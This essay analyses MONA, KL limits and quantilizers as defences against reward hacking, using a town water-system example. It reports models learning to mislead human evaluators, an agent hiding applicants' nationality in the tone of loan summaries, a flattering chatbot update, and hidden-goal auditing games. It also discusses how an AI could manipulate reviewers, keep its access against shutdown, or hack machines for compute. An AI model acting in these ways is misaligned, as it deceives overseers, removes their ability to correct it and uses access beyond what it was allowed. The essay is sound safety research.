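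A later reanalysis greatly weakens part of this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens. They estimate that at least 86% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded good. The model therefore had little chance of learning to be right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

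They then retrained a newer model with the general reward model and gave both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but it stayed near chance with the same newer model and shortened passages. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. The code had also cut about a third of the programming problems short, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the result for programs.

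Wen's team defended the design in a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They argued that inputs are often shortened in practice and that a reward model without the passage is like a person with no time to check a long document. The original paper did not give this explanation and presented its training as standard.

The study is therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary chatbot training makes models misleading, but better evidence of what happens when the judge can't see the relevant facts. An official who reads only the AI's summary is in that position. The human evaluators did have the passages, though, and they still accepted more wrong answers after training. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in commercial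 systems trained on users' ratings.

### Messages in ordinary wording

A harmful plan can also depend on information that its reader doesn't notice. In the loan experiment, ordinary RL taught an agent to leave applicants' nationality out of its summaries and convey it through tone. The agent did this even in a run where, as Farquhar and colleagues later discovered, they had accidentally reversed the penalty for mentioning nationality. It would have earned more by mentioning nationality openly, so avoiding a penalty doesn't explain its behavior in that run.

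Their explanation is that the model tended not to mention nationality before this training began, so mentioning it was rarely rewarded during training. Changing the tone was easier to learn. They suspect the tendency came from the model's earlier safety training.

This matters for developers who hope to keep an AI's reasoning readable by never penalizing what a monitor finds in it. That precaution removes one reason for an AI to hide information, but the agent in this run hid information even though it had no such penalty to avoid. Training a model to avoid a subject and later rewarding it for using that subject may be enough to cause this.

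A KL limit would do little to prevent such signals. Suppose the original model describes a borderline applicant hopefully half the time and gloomily the other half. An agent that always chooses the tone by nationality diverges from the original model by only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, per summary, and the original model might well have written any of its summaries. MONA removes the reward for such signals, but if an AI sends them for some other reason, an overseer who reads the text may approve them. Changing the applicant's nationality exposed the signal in the loan experiment, but that test works only if somebody already suspects which fact is being signaled.

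### Goals that training did not reward

An AI trained with MONA may still plan far ahead if training has given it goals of its own. The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised this problem in his 2020 essay *Arguments Against Myopic Training*, which Farquhar and colleagues credit as a main source of the concern.

Ngo starts from an equivalence. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in situation s. Ordinary RL has the same best behaviour as short-sighted training on M if its reward for moving from s to s′ is

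R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · (highest M available in s′).

The pressure-gauge example shows how this works with γ = 1. The official gave 60 points for keeping the gauges and 55 for replacing them. In July the best available rating was 60 with the old gauges and 80 without them. The formula turns January's ratings into rewards of 60 − 60 = 0 for keeping the gauges and 55 − 80 = −25 for replacing them. July's ratings don't change, because July is the last step. Under ordinary RL, the total is now 0 + 60 = 60 for keeping the gauges and −25 + 80 = 55 for replacing them, so ordinary RL keeps them, as MONA does.

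Ngo concludes that short-sighted training does not by itself produce short-sighted thinking. The official's rating depends on what the official expects to happen later, so an AI that thinks carefully about later events can predict the rating better. If that kind of thinking makes an AI dangerous, MONA may encourage it too.

Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the MONA paper, agreed with this conclusion but not with Ngo's doubts about the method. He argued that a small mistake in an ordinary reward can make a disastrous plan the best one, but a small mistake in approval seldom does, because the overseer would have to approve the disastrous action itself. The numbers above support this. Designers could set the reward for replacing the gauges at −25 only if they knew that replacing them made an 80-point rating possible in July, and they had failed to notice that hack.

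Ngo also doubts that an overseer can judge a step in advance without being exposed to manipulation. He imagines an AI that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. The overseer must predict the rest of the book to judge the opening paragraph. A detailed prediction would contain the propaganda and could influence the overseer, but a vague one could not show whether the book would sell. This problem is serious for approval that relies on simulations, and less so for an official who asks only whether a step makes sense. However, such an official can reward only plans whose value is clear without the details.

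In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, Steven Byrnes distinguishes two ways an AI might come to seek power. In the first, the AI does something slightly improper during training, nobody notices, and the reward for it leads to bolder behaviour. Byrnes grants that judging each step before it takes effect solves this problem. In the second, the AI behaves well throughout training, then acts against people in a new situation to pursue a goal that training gave it by accident.

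Byrnes thinks step-by-step approval may do little about the second. If the AI can think for an hour before each proposal, training rewards whatever thinking leads to a good rating, including planning, inventing strategies and working out how the reviewer will react. Caring about the future may also help the AI earn good ratings. Suppose the town's AI comes to care about next year's water pressure. It will propose pump repairs that the official approves, and training will strengthen the preference. If the AI later gains control of its own access to the pumps, the same preference could lead it to keep that access when the official wants to switch it off.

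Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* that training an AI for long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training task, even if each task is short. MONA comes close to such training because it rewards short steps for their expected long-term usefulness.

Holden Karnofsky, whose version of the proposal Byrnes examined, is more hopeful. He thinks an AI is noticeably less likely to acquire dangerous goals if training never rewards it for pursuing unintended outcomes. Byrnes says his argument assumes an AI that learns somewhat as a human brain does, and that the argument may not apply to language models.

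Farquhar and colleagues accept part of the objection. An AI might reason about its own goals and choose a single action that commits its later selves to pursuing them. MONA does not reward this, but the kind of AI that does well in training might do it anyway. They add that if developers give a model a lasting "character", the model may pursue hacks that this stage of training never encouraged. They consider this concern reasonable but unlikely to come true.

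No experiment with MONA has tested Byrnes's worry, which is about behaviour that never appears in training and so can't be corrected by low approval. Camera Dropbox doesn't test it because the agent was already using the hack that MONA removed.

### Why one bad step may do less harm

MONA's defenders claim that the failures it leaves are usually milder, not that it prevents every failure. Farquhar and colleagues point out that designers choose the size of a step, so they can limit the damage one step could do. Rewards for distant outcomes also give an AI reason to gather money, access or influence, which help with almost any long task. An AI that tries only to make its next step look good has less use for them, and is more likely to end up useless than dangerous.

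Karnofsky similarly argues that an AI proposing steps that look better than they are is not the kind of behaviour that leads to a catastrophe. Byrnes largely agrees. He expects the AI's explanations to grow more elaborate and eventually include false statements that reviewers can't check. But he thinks training would teach the AI to manipulate reviewers only into giving high scores, which is much less bad than manipulating them into helping it escape.

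Experience with chatbots gives this some support. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. Flattery can earn approval in a single reply, and in this case people noticed it and the company could reverse it. The same paper cites a study in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time, so one reply can still seriously harm the person who acts on it.

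Known cases also favour the claim because they include only failures that somebody noticed. The shoppers in the study by Liang and colleagues noticed only after buying. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few responses by hand can be misled, just as the evaluators in their study were.

Mild failures can do as much total harm as a rare disaster if they are common enough. Suppose an AI takes 10,000 steps a year and 5% of them each waste $2,000. The loss is $1 million a year, the same as the average loss from a $50 million disaster once every 50 years. A town might still prefer the steady loss, because the town could survive it and would have many chances to find the cause. The claim that single-step failures are milder is therefore a good reason to use MONA against catastrophes, but it is little help in estimating the total cost of ordinary mistakes.

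### Smaller steps and better-informed overseers

Breaking a large plan into small steps helps when the plan contains something harmful that is easy to miss. A ten-year programme might include a sentence on page 40 that gives the AI control of the reservoir gates. If that were a separate step, the official would have to consider it.

Short planning steps help much less when the harm is an omission. If the AI plans the water programme month by month, it never has to propose skipping the inspection. It proposes new pipe in March, pump repairs in April, and other useful work in the remaining months. The official approves twelve sensible steps and is never asked whether the inspection should wait another year. The town could deal with this by adding a list of overdue work to every step, as long as somebody knows what belongs on it.

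Requiring several approvals adds protection only if the approvals can fail separately. Suppose an official wrongly approves one harmful step in five, and a harmful plan needs five such steps. If the mistakes are independent, all five steps pass about once in 3,000 times. If the mistakes always occur together, all five pass one time in five. A commenter on Ngo's essay argued that many separate approvals would have to coincide to produce a dangerous plan. Ngo replied that the approvals are not separate, because the overseer judges every step by whether it seems to lead to the same result.

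There is more direct evidence that better information helps. Chandna and colleagues obtained 72% accuracy, rather than roughly chance, when the model and its judge could both read the whole passage. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers instead of predicted approval. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the town would benefit more from an engineer's full report than from a longer summary by the AI.

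An overseer can also ask the AI to explain each step. Farquhar and colleagues allow this but warn that it can make single-step hacking more likely, because the AI can then earn approval by explaining well. Other aids include AI critics, debates between AIs, automatically written tests, and breaking a task into smaller questions. Wen and colleagues reviewed this work in 2024 and found that most studies had not tested the aids on subtle, misleading errors. An aid that catches careless mistakes may fail on mistakes that survived training because reviewers missed them.

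### Counting the harms in familiar plans

Counting how many planted harms reviewers catch could make review seem more reliable than it is. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It identified flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on programs from Wen and colleagues' own training. Reviewers might likewise catch planted harms more often than harms that training produces.

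Old plans would make a better test. Researchers could collect 1,000 plans that officials approved fifteen years ago, use maintenance records to find those that led to serious harm, and give the original documents to new reviewers without revealing what happened. If 40 plans had done serious harm and the reviewers picked out 35 while rejecting few of the others, a careful reader could usually spot the harm in a familiar plan. If they picked out only five, an ordinary appearance would be poor evidence that a plan is safe, even if people wrote it.

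Researchers could compare how often an AI planner and human planners make each familiar choice. Suppose the engineers put off the tower inspection in 30% of comparable plans and the AI does so in 90%. Each of the AI's plans may look normal, but the difference shows that training has favoured the omission. Researchers can detect this without recognizing a harm in any single plan. They could make the same comparison for every routine task in the records, then follow the neglected ones long enough to learn whether they matter.

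Harms inside familiar plans would be rare if the AI made each choice about as often as the engineers did and its plans did no more damage over ten years than theirs. If the AI increasingly left out work not covered in the summary, and that neglect later did more damage than the engineers' plans had, such harms would be common.

These counts would not reveal an AI that behaves well while pursuing a goal of its own, because its choices would match the engineers' until it had an opportunity to act on that goal. An auditing game would be a closer test for such an AI. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits flaws in reward models and conceals that it does so. In the original game, four teams investigated a similar model. Researchers could run the game with agents trained by MONA, some with a hidden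 goal and some without, and show the teams only the steps that an overseer had approved. If the teams could not tell the two groups apart, a record of approved steps would not be evidence that an agent lacked a hidden goal.

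## How much capability does familiarity cost?

If a town keeps its AI's plans close to familiar ones, the AI may miss good plans that nobody there would think of, or that nobody would approve before seeing the results. It may also take longer to train, even if it ends up equally capable.

The loss that matters most depends on the method. An imitator rarely produces a plan its engineers would not think of, and a KL limit keeps such plans uncommon. MONA allows them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an AI trained with MONA could work at a speed and scale people can't match, or invent new strategies and explain them. But it loses any plan whose value nobody can see in advance. An official with perfect foresight would overlook no good plans, so MONA would then do as well as perfect ordinary RL.

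### Move 37

AlphaGo's Move 37 shows the difference between a move people wouldn't think of and a move they wouldn't approve of. After the 2016 match, Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. An imitator would therefore play it about once in 10,000 such positions, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would play it at most once in 100. A planner with a KL limit could play it every time if the limit allowed a divergence of 9.2 nats.

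People do sometimes find moves this rare. Lee Sedol's Move 78 in the fourth game had the same estimated odds, and it led to his only win. The greater obstacle to Move 37 would have been getting people to approve it. Top players thought it was a blunder, and if they had been rating AlphaGo's candidate moves, they would have preferred more ordinary ones. MONA would have trained AlphaGo to avoid Move 37, no matter how often it came up as a candidate.

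Experts understood the move after the game, so they might approve a similar one now. A town could learn in the same way by trying a strange pumping schedule in one district for a month. But the outcome would then influence later approvals, which weakens MONA's protection. The official could limit the damage by refusing to approve another such schedule until the engineers can explain why the first one worked. Some plans are too risky to try even once, so any benefit they offer is permanently lost.

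### How much easier judging must be than finding

MONA's advantage over imitation comes from plans that people can judge but not find. The rarer good plans are, the more accurate people's judgement must be. Suppose one in 1,000 of the AI's plans is excellent, and the official approves 90% of the excellent ones.

| Share of other plans that the official wrongly approves | Share of approved plans that are excellent |
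|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90% |

An official who wrongly approves even one plan in a hundred would mostly approve plans that are not excellent. If excellent plans were one in a million, even the official in the last row would approve more than a hundred other plans for every excellent one. People therefore have to judge plans more accurately as a search goes further beyond what they would find themselves.

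For some of the town's problems, a solution is far easier to check than to find. Finding a pumping schedule that keeps the pressure within limits in every district may take weeks, while checking it with a good hydraulic model takes minutes. But judging whether a new pipe material will last fifty years is about as hard as proposing the material.

A commenter on the post by Farquhar and colleagues drew the same conclusion. The commenter expected MONA to match ordinary RL where a good idea is obvious once proposed, to fall behind where judging an idea is hard but still easier than finding one, and to be useless where judging is harder than finding. The commenter suggested letting the judge, a weaker but trusted model, learn from outcomes as well. Rohin Shah replied that a judge trained to succeed at the task would learn to accept whatever the stronger model advised, and would no longer restrain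 it.

### What games showed from 2017 to 2022

Go is the clearest example of an AI losing a lot of capability by staying close to human play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned only from games against itself. After three days of training, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol 100–0. Part of that margin came from a better network design. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it had the same design but also used human games and hand-chosen features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, but a larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11.

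The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict experts' moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later came to prefer variations that people had not known. DeepMind (2017) said the method was powerful because it was not limited by what humans know.

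Human play can also be a useful guide. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, took networks that imitated chess and Go players and added a search that looked several moves ahead. One setting controlled how strongly the search favoured the imitator's moves. The table shows how often each version correctly predicted the move that a person chose:

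| | Imitator alone | Search with a moderate pull towards the imitator | Search with the weakest pull tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, players rated 1900–1999 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go, professional players | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

At some settings, the search won more than 90% of its games against the imitator and also predicted people's moves better than the imitator did. This is probably because strong players plan ahead, and a network trained only to copy their moves does that badly. The chess imitator in the table was clearly weaker than the players it copied, except in very fast games. Moving away from the base policy can therefore bring a planner closer to the people it imitates, at least up to a point. Under a limit on divergence from the base policy, this improvement would count as a departure.

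Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and need one another's help to do well. Jacob and colleagues used a version in which players cannot talk. With a fairly strong pull towards the imitator, their agent predicted people's moves as accurately as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much as the imitator when playing against copies of the imitator. With a much weaker pull, the agent scored about 5% more than a search with no pull.

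Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, tested agents of this kind in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players. Each game had one agent and six people. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, two agents trained to stay close to human play ranked first and third. They averaged 27% and 26% of the points, compared with an equal share of 14%. DORA, an agent trained without human games, averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The margins of error, about four percentage points, were too large to show that the best agents were better than the best people.

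DORA's method had already reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game. In a purely competitive two-player game, a sound strategy doesn't depend on the opponent's habits. With seven players, an agent has to cooperate with people, and training only against itself may teach it conventions that people don't share. After the opening, the winning agents tied their own moves only very weakly to human play, but they modelled the other players as behaving more like people. So human games helped them mainly to predict others, and the tournament provides little evidence about how much a tight limit on an agent's own behaviour would reduce its strength.

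The town's work resembles both games in some ways. A plan succeeds only if crews, contractors and residents respond as expected, so the benefits of some familiarity may make up for the lost capability. Choosing pump speeds is more like Go, and a search that isn't limited to the usual speeds may find much better ones.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Language models start with a broad range of human knowledge, so staying close to the original model might limit their capability less than it limits a Go program's. This depends on whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its old ones more reliably.

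Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on maths, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. They counted a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts each, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems on one maths benchmark than its trained version did.

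In one training run, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Lucky guesses could have inflated the original models' results, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. For most of these problems, the original model had produced at least one sound solution. It also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. The researchers conclude that the training made models better at finding solutions they could already reach.

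If they are right, staying close to the original model sacrifices little capability. A divergence of 5.5 nats is enough to make certain an answer that the original model gives once in 256 attempts, and 6.9 nats is enough for one it gives once in 1,024. The trained models had not made all of this possible improvement, since their success rate with one attempt was still more than 40 percentage points below the original model's with 256. But a planner allowed 6.9 nats can also choose, every time, a harmful plan that the base policy would choose once in 1,000 times, so a limit that preserves most capability may still be too loose to be safe.

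*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for the opposite view. A curriculum is a planned order of training tasks, often from easy to hard. If a model solves a hard problem once in a billion attempts, training on that problem alone would almost never produce a success to reward. But if easier problems first teach the model to solve the hard one once in 1,000 attempts, training on the hard problem can then raise the success rate the rest of the way. The whole change is 20.7 nats from the original model, more than a tight limit would allow.

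The dispute is therefore partly about how many attempts to allow. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, but they argue that a thousand or so is a realistic test of what a model can do. Their experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and each attempt was a single response, so the results may not apply to the agents of late 2026, which work for hours. They suggest that more training, or many rounds of interaction with an environment, might produce new abilities. They also found that a small model can learn to solve new problems by copying the solutions of a stronger one.

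### Why some developers dropped the penalty

A KL penalty can slow training even when the finished model would be no worse. Ackermann and colleagues say the developers of the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models stopped using it for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer. Yue and colleagues also left it out when they compared training algorithms, to avoid constraining learning. When they added a penalty with a weight of 0.001, the model did about as well with one attempt but much worse with 128, so in that case the penalty didn't even preserve the original model's variety.

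Dropping the penalty is reasonable when a wrong answer almost never passes the check. But rule-based rewards often include points for correct formatting, and a model may focus on earning those points. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that training without a penalty risks reward hacking when the score comes from a reward model or another language model, so they propose penalizing sharp peaks instead. MONA can be slow to train for a different reason, since developers first need a source of good approval. Heath's agent with learned approval completed its task only 11.9% of the time after a short training run.

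A theoretical result from November 2026 shows how badly a fixed KL penalty can fail to help training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, studied how often a model produces the best answer, which they call its coverage. They proved that simple reinforcement learning can raise the average reward steadily while making the best answer extremely rare. A small example shows how this can begin:

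| Plan | Rating | Probability before an update | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 1 | 20% | 19.7% |
| Common good plan | 0.9 | 60% | 61.7% |
| Twenty bad plans together | 0 | 20% | 18.6% |

The average rating before the update is 0.74. With a learning rate of 1, the update strengthens each plan by its probability times the difference between its rating and the average. This gives 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052 for the best plan and 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096 for the common one. The common plan gains more because the AI tries it three times as often. The average rating rises to 0.753, but the best plan becomes slightly rarer.

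In the worst case that Huang and colleagues construct, the original model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Training then makes that answer exponentially rarer, and the number of steps needed to recover grows roughly as e raised to a multiple of 1/√ε, where ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best possible reward. This happens even if the training algorithm measures every reward exactly.

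A KL penalty towards the original model does not prevent the collapse. To bring the reward within ε of the best, the penalty's weight can be no larger than about ε. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a shortfall of 0.01, the weight would be around 0.01, and by the formula for the best policy under a penalty, the odds between two answers could change by a factor of up to e¹⁰⁰. A penalty weak enough to allow nearly the best reward therefore allows very large departures from the original model, and begins to pull the model back only after the best answer has become very rare.

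The remedy that Huang and colleagues analyse is to use a strong penalty but repeatedly replace its reference point with the current model. For simplified versions of common training algorithms, they prove that the number of steps then grows at most as a power of 1/ε. But this solves the training problem by giving up the limit on total distance. If every round reaches its optimum, t rounds with a penalty of weight β lead to

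new(x) ∝ base(x) · exp(t · R(x)/β),

which is the policy that a single penalty of weight β/t would allow. After 100 rounds, a weight of 1 has the same effect as a weight of 0.01.

Developers can also avoid the collapse without going far from the original model. If a model gives the best answer once in six attempts, 25 attempts will include it 99% of the time. Picking the best-rated of the 25 moves the policy at most 2.3 nats from the original model. This takes 25 times as much computation per answer, and it works only if the score identifies the best answer correctly. So at least in this example, the slow training comes from the algorithm, and a planner could stay close and still do well.

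### When a computer can check the answer

Suppose an AI tries to refute a mathematical conjecture that most experts believe, and writes its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. An expert who had to approve the first steps in advance might well call them a waste of time. The proof checker makes that approval unnecessary because it almost never accepts a false proof. Developers can therefore search for extremely rare proofs and still trust the ones that pass. Keeping the search close to familiar mathematics would give up discoveries and do almost nothing to make the accepted proofs more reliable.

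MONA need not reduce capability here either. If the AI submits a complete proof as a single step, the checker's verdict is the immediate reward for that step. There are no later rewards to ignore, so MONA and ordinary RL train the AI in the same way. The two differ only if the work has several steps, such as choosing a lemma one day and using it the next.

A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to make sure that the statement means what they intended. The checker also doesn't examine what an agent did while looking for the proof. An agent that works for days on a networked computer could break into other machines to get more computing power and then submit a valid proof.

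Few of the town's decisions allow a check this strict. The AI could search freely for pumping schedules inside a trusted hydraulic model, because engineers could test the model against real pressure readings. Nobody has a similar test for a maintenance budget, and the harm from a bad one may appear only after ten years. The town could therefore let the AI depart from the engineers' usual practice when it schedules pumping, but keep it close to that practice when it plans maintenance.

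### Whether developers would accept the loss

Even if a cautious method benefits society on balance, a developer may reject it because rivals would gain customers. This is a particular problem for MONA, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to produce agents that often look worse, because ordinary RL pushes the measured reward higher. In their programming task, the MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs, so a customer who saw only those scores would have chosen the wrong agent. Independent tests that developers can't use in training would make the comparison fairer.

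A commenter on their post asked why companies had not already adopted MONA if it worked. Shah, who works at one of these companies, would not speculate about their reasons, but he thought he could probably suggest improvements to how any of them was run. Developers also had little to gain from MONA, because there was little serious reward hacking at the time. Its lack of adoption by early 2025 is therefore weak evidence against it. The decision to drop the KL penalty for rule-checked tasks is also weak evidence about how developers would treat a safety measure, because the penalty's protection mattered least on those tasks.

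Farquhar hopes for a coalition in favour of AI systems that are good enough and do not pursue their goals as hard as possible. He thinks people might support this if they felt sure they would still get the benefits they want from AI, but he calls it "a hope and a gamble".

Such a coalition might not last. Suppose, using invented figures, that MONA saves each developer $30 million a year in damage from failures. A developer that uses it alone loses $50 million in sales to less careful rivals, while developers that all use it lose only $10 million each. If everyone adopts MONA, each developer is $20 million better off than if nobody does. But any one of them could then gain another $20 million by dropping it, winning $50 million in sales from the others and losing $30 million more to damage. The coalition would need a way to check how its members train their systems and a penalty of more than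 $20 million for leaving.

Such enforcement would be less necessary if MONA reduced capability less. If a developer lost only $25 million in sales by using MONA when its rivals didn't, the $30 million saving would be reason enough to use it, whatever they did. Making developers pay for more of the harm their systems cause would have a similar effect. If neither happens, developers are most likely to abandon caution where it costs them the most sales, which may be in the ambitious, open-ended work where hidden failures could do the most damage.
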